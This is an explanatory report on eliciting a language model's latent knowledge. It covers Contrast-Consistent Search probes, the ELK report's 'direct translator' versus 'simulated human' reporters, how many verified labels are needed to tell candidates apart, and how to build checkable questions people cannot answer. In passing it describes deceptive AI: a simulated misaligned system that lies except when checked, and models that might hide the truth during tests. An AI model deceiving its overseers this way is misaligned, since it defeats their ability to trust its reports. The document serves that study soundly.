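# Finding verifiable questions that a model can answer but humans cannot

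## Why answers beyond human reach would help to read a model's knowledge

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. What it writes can differ from the information it holds. If training rewards imitating human writing, the model may learn to repeat human misconceptions. If training rewards text that human raters like, the model may learn to make errors that the raters cannot catch. Researchers call the information inside the model latent knowledge, whether or not it appears in the output. Since the early 2020s, several groups have tried to read this knowledge from the network's internal workings instead of its output.

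Methods for reading a model's knowledge can find signals that behave like "true" and "false", but it is hard to tell what these signals track. The facts help a model predict human text, but so does an accurate picture of what people believe, because people wrote the text. On most questions, the facts and people's beliefs agree, so a signal could track either. A question could distinguish between them if the model had learned the answer, people did not know it, and someone had a way to check it.

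### Reading truth from activations

As a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates some property of the sentence, for instance whether it is true. Most probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

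p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the sentence x, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the S-shaped squeezing function. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's activations lie.

Researchers usually train a probe on statements that people have already labeled true or false, which limits the training data to questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and searches for a direction in the model that follows this rule. Few features other than truth should follow it, so the search may find something close to truth.

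The method uses contrast pairs. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", runs the model on both, and records the activations at the end of each. Before fitting anything, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Kaarel Hänni notes in an essay on finding concepts in models by their logical shape that, without this step, the search could find a feature that registers only whether the text ends in "Yes". Such a feature satisfies the rule perfectly but carries no information about cats.

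The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and CCS adjusts the weights to make the sum of two penalties small across all the pairs:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Suppose a partly trained probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Both penalties are needed to rule out trivial solutions, because a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would incur only the confidence penalty, of 0.25, and one that gave 0 to everything would incur only the consistency penalty, of 1. The method answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is "Yes".

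A probe with the two numbers swapped, giving 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", would have the same loss of 0.05 but would conclude that cats are not mammals. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. For their accuracy figures, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test set, which requires labels. An appendix describes a way to choose without labels. If two statements from opposite groups are joined with "and", the joint statement must be false, so the group it lands in is the false one. This requires a model that can handle "and". It also works about as well on a person's opinions as on the facts, since people too reject a conjunction when they reject half of it. The method can therefore identify which group means "true" without showing whether the groups reflect the facts or someone's opinions.

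Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, sorting news by topic and choosing the sensible ending to a story. On the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. The researchers also tried putting a string of absurd answers in front of each question. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to know correct answers that it did not give, although a string of correct answers had a similar effect, and the researchers concede that the odd format may have caused the drop.

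None of this separates the two explanations from which the problem started. An ordinary reader can do all ten tasks, and on tasks of that sort a direction that follows the facts and a direction that follows human opinion would earn nearly the same score. (Nor is a direction of either kind guaranteed: *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports that methods of this family can settle on some other prominent feature.)

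### A short list of candidates

Collin Burns, one of the paper's authors, has argued that the remaining ambiguity may nevertheless be small. His argument has four steps, and he presents each as a hypothesis.

The argument starts from a guess that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, meaning features that behave like a truth value whether or not they track the truth. When the model reads a question with an answer attached, it is useful to represent whether the answer is right and whether a person would think it right. It is hardly ever useful to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think it right, unless the prompt asks for that. Critics have replied that a model could contain vastly many truth-like features, which would leave far more candidates to tell apart.

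If there are only a few truth-like features, a researcher can list them. Nothing in CCS favors one over another, so the researcher can run it, keep the feature it finds, and search again for another low-loss feature that does not correlate with the first. Repeating this gives a set of candidates.

The third step is that one of the candidates is the model's own belief. The argument depends most on this step, which also has the least evidence. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented something like "what a human would say is true" and nothing further. His argument for later models is a thought experiment in which a model is shown very hard questions that it can answer and no human can, along with the right answers, and is then asked a new question of the same kind. A good predictor of text should continue with another correct answer. To do so, it has to work out what is true rather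 than what people think, so it should come to represent the truth of such statements internally, much as models represent the mood of a passage because mood helps to predict the next sentence.

Burns was about 75 to 80% confident in this, and most of that confidence depended on being allowed to adjust the model by prompting or further training. One commenter gave it better than even odds and thought a model may well represent the truth in some form, but saw the main question for a probe as whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode from the activations than "give whatever answer the training rewards". The thought experiment does not settle that question. Burns and colleagues state a related limit in the paper, which is that the method can work only where the model is able to evaluate a statement and does so as it reads.

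If all three steps work, little remains to be done. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so one bit is enough to choose between two candidates and three bits are enough to choose among eight. Burns imagines that between one and three bits would remain at this stage, and adds that even ten, which would mean 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. The approach is attractive when labels are scarce because fitting a probe from scratch means setting thousands of weights, whereas here the search has already fitted them and labels are needed only to choose among the candidates.

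### The simulated human and the direct translator

The two most important candidates had names before CCS existed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates locks and other machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the system is a model that predicts what a camera will show next, given the camera's view so far and a proposed series of actions. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge a plan by the predicted video. But the video can be the same whether a plan keeps the diamond safe or lets a thief leave a convincing fake on the pedestal. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the model must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone.

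The obvious remedy is to ask the model. The developers add a second output, which the report calls the reporter, to the network and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple situations, in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

At least two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator expresses the prediction model's account of events in human terms. The simulated human (called the "human simulator" in the report) takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulated human answers that it is still there.

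In the simple situations the two give the same answers, so they have the same loss, and nothing in the data favours either. Adding more examples of the same sort does not help, because a person's label is by construction what the simulated human outputs. Human error makes matters worse. Wherever the person who labels an example gets it wrong, the simulated human copies the mistake and scores a point, and the direct translator loses one for being right. The cases look like this, on the assumption that the model itself knows the answer:

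| What people think | Where the label comes from | Simulated human | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are right | A person or a check | Agrees with the label | Agrees with the label |
| They are wrong | A person | Agrees with the label | Contradicts the label |
| They have no idea | A check | Near chance | Agrees with the label |
| They are wrong | A check | Contradicts the label | Agrees with the label |

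Only the last two rows favour the direct translator, and both need a label that doesn't come from human opinion. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that the direct translator would gain an advantage from a training set where human observers could not tell what happened but the developers had some other way of knowing.

They also explain why they think it is not enough. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result, knowing what the plan was. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observers think of 12, 90 and 17, find no sign of those and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough human observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses,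 would get every example right. It would fail only later, on an attack that relies on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues next let AI assistants teach the operator new science. A reporter could still get every example right by simulating a better-informed human, one who reasons with the best picture of the world that people can practically reach with such help. A further proposal, in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best, fails for a different reason. That model may not represent familiar things such as diamonds and robbers, so it is unclear how people could use it to label anything beyond the video itself.

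A set of questions must therefore be beyond the best-informed people the model could plausibly imitate, with whatever help they would have had. A question that stumps only casual readers is weak evidence. The pessimism also carries over only partly to Burns's project. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, whatever reporter the training might produce. Burns takes an empirical view and asks only for a way to choose among candidates that a search has already found in an actual model. A simulated human that improves along with the people who write the labels is a serious threat to Christiano and colleagues' project, but it matters for Burns's only if the model contains one.

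### A test without labels

Burns thought that distinguishing what a model believes from what a human would say might not require labels. Suppose these are the model's only two truth-like features, and a search has found both without revealing which is which. Because the model knows more than people do, there should be hard statements that only the model can evaluate. On those statements, the feature that imitates a human should give a probability near 50%, since a person wouldn't know the answer, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. If one candidate gives 0.52, 0.47 and 0.50 on three such statements and the other gives 0.97, 0.04 and 0.95, the second should be the model's belief.

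A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong. If they think they have all the relevant facts but are being deceived or have missed something subtle, a simulated human will be as confident as the model. The two candidates would then confidently disagree, and the test could not distinguish between them. Burns accepted that there are many such cases, but replied that the researcher can pick examples on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work, then raised a different worry, that a deceptive model might not represent the truth at all during the test.

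The reply is sound as far as it goes, but whoever picks the questions must establish, without knowing the answers, that people have no opinion on them and that the model has a correct one. Having checked answers removes much of this difficulty. Questions on which people are confidently wrong, which Burns had to exclude, then become the most useful, because the simulated human gives a definite wrong answer that can be detected by comparing it with the label.

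Confidence is a weak stand-in for correctness. The label-free test will choose the most confident candidate even if none of them tracks the truth, and its result will give no sign of the problem. With checked answers, the researcher can see in that case that every candidate performs at chance, and can conclude that the third step of Burns's argument has failed for this model and this search. The researcher can also use the answers to determine which end of the chosen signal means "true", without needing the method based on "and".

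Some candidates are not ordinary people. Burns mentions "what a misaligned AI system would say", meaning the imagined output of a system whose aims conflict with its users' aims. This candidate knows everything the model knows, so it would not be near 50% on any question the model can answer. He sketches a separate method for it, based on the idea that a simulated liar must keep track of when it lies. Labels are more direct, because they count against the candidate whenever it answers falsely, but they give no protection against an imagined liar that tells the truth whenever somebody can check. In *Possible ways to expand on “Discovering Latent Knowledge”*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues add a particular individual and the scientific consensus to the viewpoints that CCS might recover by mistake. The scientific consensus is hard to expose, because doing so takes a question that science had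 not settled when the model learned from it.

The labels must help distinguish the truth from human opinion, and the easiest ones to suggest do not. Hänni and colleagues propose adding a few labelled examples such as "1+1=2" to the CCS loss. Hänni relates this to two theories of truth. CCS looks for something coherent, as the coherence theory requires, and a few labelled facts would add the correspondence theory's requirement that it also match the world. He thinks a small number of labels might be enough to identify a concept. But everyone knows that 1+1=2, and the simulated human gets it right too, so this label fits human opinion as well as it fits the truth.

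### Three conditions on a deciding question

A deciding question, one that can separate the candidates, must meet three conditions. It needs a trusted label, which is a verdict of true or false based on a check rather than on anyone's opinion. The model must know the answer, meaning that the information is present in its activations when it reads the question. And people must not know the answer, including the well-informed people the model might imitate.

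Whether the diamond is still in the vault can be a question that meets every requirement except having a label. If the thief's fake is good and nobody can enter the building, the prediction model may know that the diamond is gone while the people outside do not, and no one can check. The two candidates give different answers, but without a label we can't use the difference to choose between them. This is also the kind of question people would most like answered reliably, so a probe chosen on checkable questions will have to carry over to it.

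Whether the next toss of a fair coin will land heads is a poor test question because the model doesn't know the answer. The answer is easy to check after the toss, but neither people nor the model know it beforehand, so the direct translator has no knowledge to translate. Both candidates should score about 50%, and any difference between them is luck.

Burns and colleagues give "Is 22+59=237?" as an example of the questions their method should answer, but humans can answer it too. Anyone can check that the sum is 81, so a capable model knows it and so does the person the model might be imitating. More sums like this wouldn't help show whether the method has found what the model knows or what that person would believe.

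## How many questions are needed and how to count the overlap

In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns credits Beth Barnes with the idea of separating the two candidates on inputs that only the model can evaluate. One such question is rarely enough, because the simulated human has an even chance of matching a yes/no label by luck. With seven questions, its chance of matching every label falls to 1 in 128.

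Real question sets also contain questions that everybody can answer and questions that nobody can. Two numbers describe such a mixture. The knowledge gap is the share of questions the model can answer minus the share people can answer, and it largely determines how many labels the researcher must collect. The overlap is the share of deciding questions in the set. The formulas and figures below were calculated for this report from textbook statistics, except where a source is named.

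### From the gap to a number of labels

When half the answers to a set of yes/no questions are "Yes", a model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest gets half of its guesses right. Its accuracy is therefore k + (1 − k)/2, or (1 + k)/2. Likewise, people who can answer a share h have an accuracy of (1 + h)/2. A model that can answer 60% of the questions scores 80%, and people who can answer 20% score 60%. These formulas require a balanced set. If 70% of the answers were "No", a model with k = 0 that always answered "No" would score 70%, and the formula would put k at 40%.

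Suppose that one candidate, the model's belief, is right as often as the model, and that every rival is right as often as people are. The researcher picks the candidate that agrees with the most labels. To see how often this goes wrong, compare the belief with a single rival and give each question a score: +1 if only the belief is right, −1 if only the rival is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the difference between the two accuracies, (k − h)/2. The researcher can choose wrongly only if the average score over n questions is zero or less, which means that it has fallen at least (k − h)/2 short of its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a shortfall for independent scores within a fixed range. For scores between −1 and 1 it gives

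probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−n(k − h)²/8)

With K candidates there are K − 1 rivals, and the probability that at least one of them catches up with the belief is at most K − 1 times as large. If the researcher will tolerate an error probability of δ, it is enough to have

n = 8 ln((K − 1)/δ) / (k − h)²

labels, rounded up. For δ = 0.01, a 1% chance of a wrong choice, the formula gives these numbers:

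| Candidates K | Gap 1 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 bit) | 37 | 231 | 3,685 | about 368,000 |
| 8 (3 bits) | 53 | 328 | 5,241 | about 524,000 |
| 1,024 (10 bits) | 93 | 577 | 9,229 | about 923,000 |
| 2²⁰ (20 bits) | 148 | 924 | 14,775 | about 1.5 million |
| 2³⁰⁰ (300 bits) | 1,701 | 10,628 | 170,040 | about 17 million |

The number of labels needed depends far more on the gap than on the number of candidates. Going from 2 candidates to 1,024 multiplies the number of labels by 2.5, while narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by 100. This supports Burns's remark that ten remaining bits would probably not be very different from one to three, provided that the questions are good. With a gap of 0.01, even a single bit requires hundreds of thousands of labels.

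If the researcher also uses the labels to find out which end of each signal means "true", each candidate counts as two, the original and its reverse, so K − 1 in the formula becomes 2K − 1. For two candidates, the number of questions needed rises from 37 to 46 at a gap of 1 and from 231 to 286 at a gap of 0.4.

The figures are upper limits, often well above the number of labels needed. At a gap of 1, the belief is always right and each rival guesses, so 7 labels are enough for two candidates and 17 for 1,024. If a model knows 60% of the answers, people know 20%, and the guesses are independent, a normal approximation gives a requirement of 50 to 60 labels instead of 231.

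Two sets with the same gap can also need very different numbers of labels. If the model knows everything and people know 90%, the gap is 0.1 and about 90 labels are enough. If the model knows 10% and people know nothing, the gap is the same but about 1,080 labels are needed. The second set needs more because each candidate may be right by luck on a question that nobody can answer, which adds noise, while a question that everyone can answer doesn't change the comparison. A researcher who has to dilute a set should therefore prefer questions that are too easy to questions that are too hard.

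When neither the model nor people know any of the answers, k and h are both 0 and the formula divides by zero. No number of labels is enough for such questions. Examples include asking for the result of a coin toss or the factors of a number too large for the model to factor.

People can also hold false beliefs instead of guessing. If they are confidently wrong on a share w of the questions, their accuracy is (1 + h − w)/2, and the gap becomes k − h + w. With k = 0.6, h = 0.2 and w = 0.2, the gap is 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the number of labels needed for two candidates falls from 231 to 103. The model's false beliefs require the same correction, but they narrow the gap.

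### If there are vastly more candidates

The formula takes K as given, and critics of Burns's proposal think K could be enormous. A commenter on his essay called a few thousand truth-like features an optimistic estimate and argued that 2 to the power of hundreds was likely.

The comment shows that this is possible with a construction. Suppose each fact has its own coordinate in the list of activations, where the fact has 1 and its negation has −1, and both have zeros everywhere else. Any direction whose entries are all 1 or −1 then gives each fact and its negation opposite values, which is the consistency that CCS looks for. With three facts there are eight such directions, one for each way of calling the facts true or false. With d facts there are 2^d, and only one of them labels all the facts correctly.

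The commenter didn't expect real networks to store facts in this way, and suggested that a network may instead encode groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. If training later rewards a representation of the truth, the network can build it by selecting the right combination of groups. Every other combination would also be a truth-like feature.

A reply put a much lower limit on the number of features, arguing that a network cannot learn more features than its parameters can hold. The number of parameters grows roughly as d² log d, where d is the width of a layer. For a width of 4,096 and a constant of 1, the limit is about 140 million features, so identifying one takes about 27 bits. Even if all of those features were truth-like, 187 labels would be enough at a gap of 1. The first commenter answered that the limit did not apply, because "feature" in the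 original comment meant only a direction with a low CCS loss. A layer of that width can have 2^4,096 such directions, and choosing among them would take up to 22,750 labels at the same gap.

Both counts can be right, because the 2^d directions are all mixtures of d independent ones. But CCS returns directions, and its loss doesn't distinguish the independent ones from the mixtures. The commenter's count is therefore the relevant one for CCS, unless someone finds a further condition that excludes the mixtures. The commenter thought such a condition might improve the method but didn't know what it would be.

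Later theory shows that a layer's width limits the number of features less than it seems to. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that if at most s features are active on any one text, on the order of s² log m neurons are enough for linear probes to read m features to within a small error. For a given s, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They also prove that the number of neurons needed cannot be much lower, and that it hardly changes if the probe includes a constant and a squashing function, as in CCS.

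The theorem concerns what a layer could store, and it depends on most features being inactive most of the time. "What Bill Gates would say" could meet that condition if the model represents it only when it is relevant to the text, but a feature that classifies every statement as true or false does not. If all the features can vary freely on every statement, d neurons can hold at most d of them in linearly readable form. Garg and colleagues' result therefore allows a huge number of viewpoints that a model represents only occasionally, while Burns's guess was about the few it represents consistently.

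Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how many directions CCS can find by running the search repeatedly on two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% to 91% after he excluded the first direction. Roger adds that mixtures of good directions are often good too. If each of the 20 directions can be included in a mixture or left out, specifying a mixture takes at least 20 bits, far more than Burns expected.

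In the table, 20 bits require 148 labels at a gap of 1 and 924 at a gap of 0.4, which is feasible. The true number of distinct candidates may also be much smaller. One of the people behind CCS replied that it mattered how many of the directions were functionally equivalent, meaning that they sort statements into true and false in roughly the same way. In another experiment, Roger removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels, which suggests that the 20 directions contained parts of the same information. But Roger used only tasks that people can do, and only datasets on which a labeled probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Directions that agree on such tasks could still disagree on questions people can't answer.

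A researcher should therefore count candidates by the answers they give. Two directions that give identical answers on all the questions of interest count as one candidate, however far apart they point. Counting this way helps only if the search limits the possible patterns of answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proves that for every way of sorting a set of statements into two groups, some probe produces it with a CCS loss of zero. If all those probes were candidates, there would be 2^n patterns on n questions. Each new labelled question would double the number of candidates, so testing could never catch up. The proof does not guarantee that these probes are linear, and restricting the search to linear probes keeps the number of patterns much lower once there are many more questions than neurons.

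### Rivals that almost match the truth

Choosing among 2^300 candidates looks manageable, since it requires only 1,701 labels at a gap of 1 (last row of the table). The commenter who raised the objection also thought that thousands of bits could choose among that many features. But fitting a probe from scratch takes about as much information, hundreds or thousands of bits, so the choice now needs more than Burns had in mind.

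The table also assumes that every rival scores no better than people do, but some of the 2^300 mixtures would differ from the truth only on one small group of facts. Suppose the belief is right on every test question and a rival is wrong on one in a hundred. On average, the rival's first mistake comes after 100 questions, and it takes 459 labels to expose a mistake with 99% probability. Ruling out 2^300 rivals of this kind would take about 21,000 labels. No number of labels can rule out a rival that is wrong only on matters the test leaves out.

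Farquhar and colleagues expect such rivals to exist in advanced systems. A capable agent needs to simulate other agents, including very capable ones, and may represent their knowledge much as it represents its own. It might also simulate an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point under investigation, because imagining that it is mistaken can help it reason. Some of these simulated viewpoints might appear only with a particular prompt. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the limited facts available for checking may not separate the candidates, even for someone who only wants true predictions and doesn't care whose beliefs they are.

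The evidence for this is mostly conceptual, as they acknowledge. They built a set of statements that suggested a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to test whether CCS would pick up the beliefs of someone with that stance. The resulting classifiers were inconsistent and inaccurate. They suggest several explanations, including an error in their code and the limits of Chinchilla, the 2022 model they mostly used. Most of them still think there is a 90 to 95% chance that CCS can find the beliefs of simulated others, though they are less confident than before the experiment.

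This is a reason to make a question set varied as well as large. If two candidates differ on only one group of facts, a hundred questions from each of ten fields are more likely to cover it than a thousand questions from one source.

### The gap and the overlap

The two accuracies determine the gap but leave the overlap uncertain. With k = 0.6 and h = 0.2 the gap is 0.4, and the overlap can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. It depends on how many questions the model and people both know. Here are three ways in which 1,000 questions could produce the same accuracies of 80% and 60%:

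| Who knows the answer | People's knowledge lies wholly inside the model's | The two are unrelated | They know nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model (deciding questions) | 400 | 480 | 600 |
| Both | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Only people | 0 | 80 | 200 |
| Nobody | 400 | 320 | 200 |

The gap equals the share of questions that only the model knows minus the share that only people know. The overlap is therefore at least as large as the gap, and the two are equal only when people know nothing that the model doesn't. If the model knows one half of a set and people know the other half, half the questions are deciding questions, but both score 75% and the gap is zero. Comparing the candidates' total scores would then be useless. Splitting the questions by subject might fix this. For example, if the model is strong on obscure chemistry and people are strong on local news, the gap within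 the chemistry questions could be close to 1.

To estimate the overlap, the researcher needs to put the same questions to the model and to a person, and record both results for each question. If their guesses are independent, then

overlap = 2 × (share where the model is right and the person wrong − share where both are wrong)

The subtraction works because, among the questions the person got wrong, the model's guesses were right as often as wrong. Its lucky and unlucky guesses therefore cancel, leaving only the questions the model knew. The difference is doubled because a person who guesses gets half of the deciding questions right, and the count leaves those out. In the middle column of the table, the model would be right and the person wrong on 320 questions, and both would be wrong on 80. Twice the difference is 480, which is the correct number.

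For 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows, the estimate has an expected value of zero and a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. A measured overlap of 5% on a set of that size is therefore consistent with no overlap.

### Lucky guesses that look like finds

Asking a model and a person many questions and keeping those that only the model gets right will seem to find deciding questions even where there are none. If neither knows the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions, the model will guess about 500 correctly. The person will get about half of those wrong, so the researcher will keep about 250 questions that the model only guessed correctly.

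The problem is worst when deciding questions are rare. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are deciding questions, and neither the model nor the person knows the answers to the other 950. The procedure keeps about 25 of the 50, because the person guesses the rest correctly. It also keeps about 237 of the 950, so about nine out of ten of the questions it keeps are not deciding questions.

Asking more people does little to reduce the false finds, because they come from the model's lucky guesses. Requiring five people to all get a question wrong will remove questions that some people know. But people guess both on questions that only the model can answer and on questions that nobody, including the model, can answer, so the stricter rule discards the same proportion of each.

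Asking the model the same question several times helps separate knowledge from lucky guesses only if each guess is independent. The model would then get all five attempts right on 1 in 32 of the questions where it is guessing. But a model that always favours the more familiar-sounding answer will repeat a lucky guess as reliably as an answer it has learned. Rewording the question may or may not change the guess.

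Using the false finds to choose between candidates would produce a result that only looks decisive. The researcher kept only questions that the model answered correctly and the person answered incorrectly, so a candidate that copies the model's stated answers scores 100% on the 250 questions and one that copies the person's scores 0%. This is the largest possible gap, even though neither the model nor the person knew anything about these questions.

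One remedy is to make claims only about groups of questions. The formula for the overlap gives about zero on the 1,000 questions that nobody knows, because the 250 that the model gets right and the person gets wrong cancel out the 250 that both get wrong. A researcher can use the formula to show that about half of a set consists of deciding questions, but can't tell which half. That is enough to choose a probe, because the researcher can score the candidates on the whole group, where the guesses average out.

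Another remedy is to test the model on new questions. The researcher uses a first batch to identify a promising type of question, such as a subject or a source, then draws new questions of that type and keeps all of them, whatever the results. If the first batch looked good only by luck, the model's accuracy on the new questions will be about 50%. With 200 new questions, it should then fall between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. This is especially important after a search through many types. If the researcher tries 50 types with 20 questions each, and the model knows none of the answers, it will still get at least 15 questions right on about one type by chance.

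Open-ended questions make lucky guesses less likely. If a guesser has 100 equally plausible answers to choose from, only about 10 of 1,000 unknown questions will end up as false finds, and with 1,000 plausible answers only about one will. Asking for the year of an obscure event therefore produces fewer false finds than asking whether it happened before 1850. Partial knowledge can reduce the number of plausible answers. Someone who knows the century has 100 years to choose from, and someone who knows the reign may have 12.

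A probe needs statements that are true or false, so the researcher has to turn an open question back into statements by attaching possible answers. The wrong answers must be about as plausible as the right one, or a candidate could reject them just for being implausible. If each question has ten options and the candidate picks the one it rates most likely to be true, the number of labeled questions needed for two candidates at a gap of 0.4 falls from 231 to 72. Fewer correct answers are then due to luck, so each question gives more information about what the candidate tracks.

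### Wrong labels and guesses that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Random errors increase the number of labels needed but do little other harm. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of what the model or people think, the difference in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2e and the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e)². At a gap of 0.4 with two candidates, 5% wrong labels raise the requirement from 231 to 285, and 10% raise it to 360.

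Errors that match human opinion are far more damaging, because they give points to the simulated human. In a set of 1,000 questions with a gap of 0.1, the model's belief should lead by about 50 correct answers. Suppose that on 25 of the questions the label repeats a common mistake that the model doesn't make. Each of those questions would have favored the belief by one point with a correct label, but now favors the simulated human by one point. That is a swing of 50 points, which cancels the lead. An error rate of 2.5% is therefore enough to make the test useless, and adding more questions from the same source won't fix it. Spot checks of the labels are more useful if they focus on questions where the label matches the human answer and the model's answer differs.

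Hoeffding's inequality also requires the questions to be independent, but questions often come in clusters. Ten questions about the same battle, or ten rows from the same table, may all depend on whether the model saw one document. If the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, they count as one question, and a requirement of 231 labels becomes 2,310. For weaker dependence, survey researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so the 231 labels become about 855. Taking one question from each of many documents usually takes less labelling.

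The model's guesses may also be related to people's, because it learned from what people wrote. When it doesn't know an answer, it may guess the same way an ordinary reader would. The model is then less often right where the person is wrong, which reduces false finds, but the estimate of the overlap is also distorted. If the two always guessed alike in the middle column of the table above, they would both be wrong on half of the 320 questions that nobody knows. The formula would then give an overlap of 16% instead of the true 48%.

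The researcher needs open-ended questions to check whether the model's guesses are related to people's, because everyone who misses a yes/no question gives the same wrong answer. Two independent guessers choosing among 100 plausible answers would give the same wrong answer about 1% of the time. If the model and people give the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions they both miss, their guesses are related and the estimated overlap is probably too low.

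## Choosing checkable questions that people cannot answer

A question can have a trusted label even if nobody can work out the answer from the question alone, because the label can come from how the question was made. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two primes. Nobody else may be able to recover the primes from the product, but the person who multiplied them already knows the answer.

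### Where the labels can come from

Besides building a question from its solution in this way, a researcher can have a machine work out the answer by fixed rules, for instance by running a program to see what it prints. The answer can also come from a record that the people taking the test can't see, such as the price in a private contract or the year on a document in an archive. For other questions, the researcher has to wait for an event or measure something. The entries below are rough judgments based on how each method works, not measured rates.

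| Source of the label | Cost | Errors | Risk that the answer was in the training data | Adjustable difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the question from its solution | Almost nothing | Very few, mostly faults in the generator | Very low with fresh random material | Yes, finely |
| Machine checking | Usually cents, much more for formal proofs | Few, mostly bugs or a mismatch between the code and the words | Low with newly written tasks | Yes |
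| Hidden record | Low once someone has found the record | As many as the record contains, often mistakes people commonly make | High for anything public | Roughly, by choosing more obscure records |
| Waiting for an event | Little money, but weeks or years | Few if the question says how to settle it | None if the event comes after the training data ends | Roughly, by asking further ahead |
| Measurement | Often high | Measurement noise, which repeated measurements can estimate | None until someone publishes the result | Hardly |

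A model can only know what an archive's records say if it saw that information during training. But a person wrote the information down, so the model may have learned it as something that person would say. Questions about memorized records can therefore distinguish what the model knows from what an ordinary reader believes, but not from what the archivist believes.

Machines can check answers to many kinds of questions. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a contest in which language models set one another machine-checkable tasks. Most of the work concerns predicting the output of a short program, but the paper lists other possible tasks, including proofs in Lean (a language in which a computer can check each step), code that must pass a set of tests, physics simulations, and chess endgames. The Syzygy tablebase, a chess database, holds the exact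 result of every legal position with up to seven pieces. Ordinary mathematics questions can also be written as programs. One line of Python gives the remainder when 137²⁵ is divided by 143, which is 111, while a person would need some number theory to find it by hand.

Their examples also show how a correct machine can produce a wrong label. One program looks for solutions to x² − 5y² = 44 but tries only whole numbers from −100 to 100. It misses x = 1,487 and y = 665, along with infinitely many others, so its output would be a wrong answer to "What are the solutions?" The sample chess position has the two kings on neighboring squares, which the rules forbid, so the tablebase doesn't cover it. Lean also rejects GPT-5's proof that two natural numbers that divide each other are equal. The theorem is true, so a statement shouldn't be labeled false just because a proof of it was rejected. In all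 three cases the fault is a mismatch between what the program checks and what the English sentence says, so spot checks of machine labels should compare the two.

### Wording that gives the answer away

The statements "8,051 = 83 × 97" and "the smaller prime factor of 8,051 ends in 3" are both true, and a researcher who started from 83 and 97 can label both. Anyone with a calculator can check the first, but checking the second requires finding the factors. This takes a minute or two for a four-digit number. For a number with several hundred digits, a statement of the first kind is still easy to check, but one of the second kind may be impossible for anyone to check. A set of statements of the first kind would test multiplication, which people with calculators can do as well as any model.

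Showing people a proposed solution makes a question easier only when checking a solution is easier than finding one. The statement "This program prints 111" doesn't help the reader, who still has to work out what the program prints. In factoring, puzzles and proofs, checking is easier, so the researcher should ask about a property of the solution without showing the solution.

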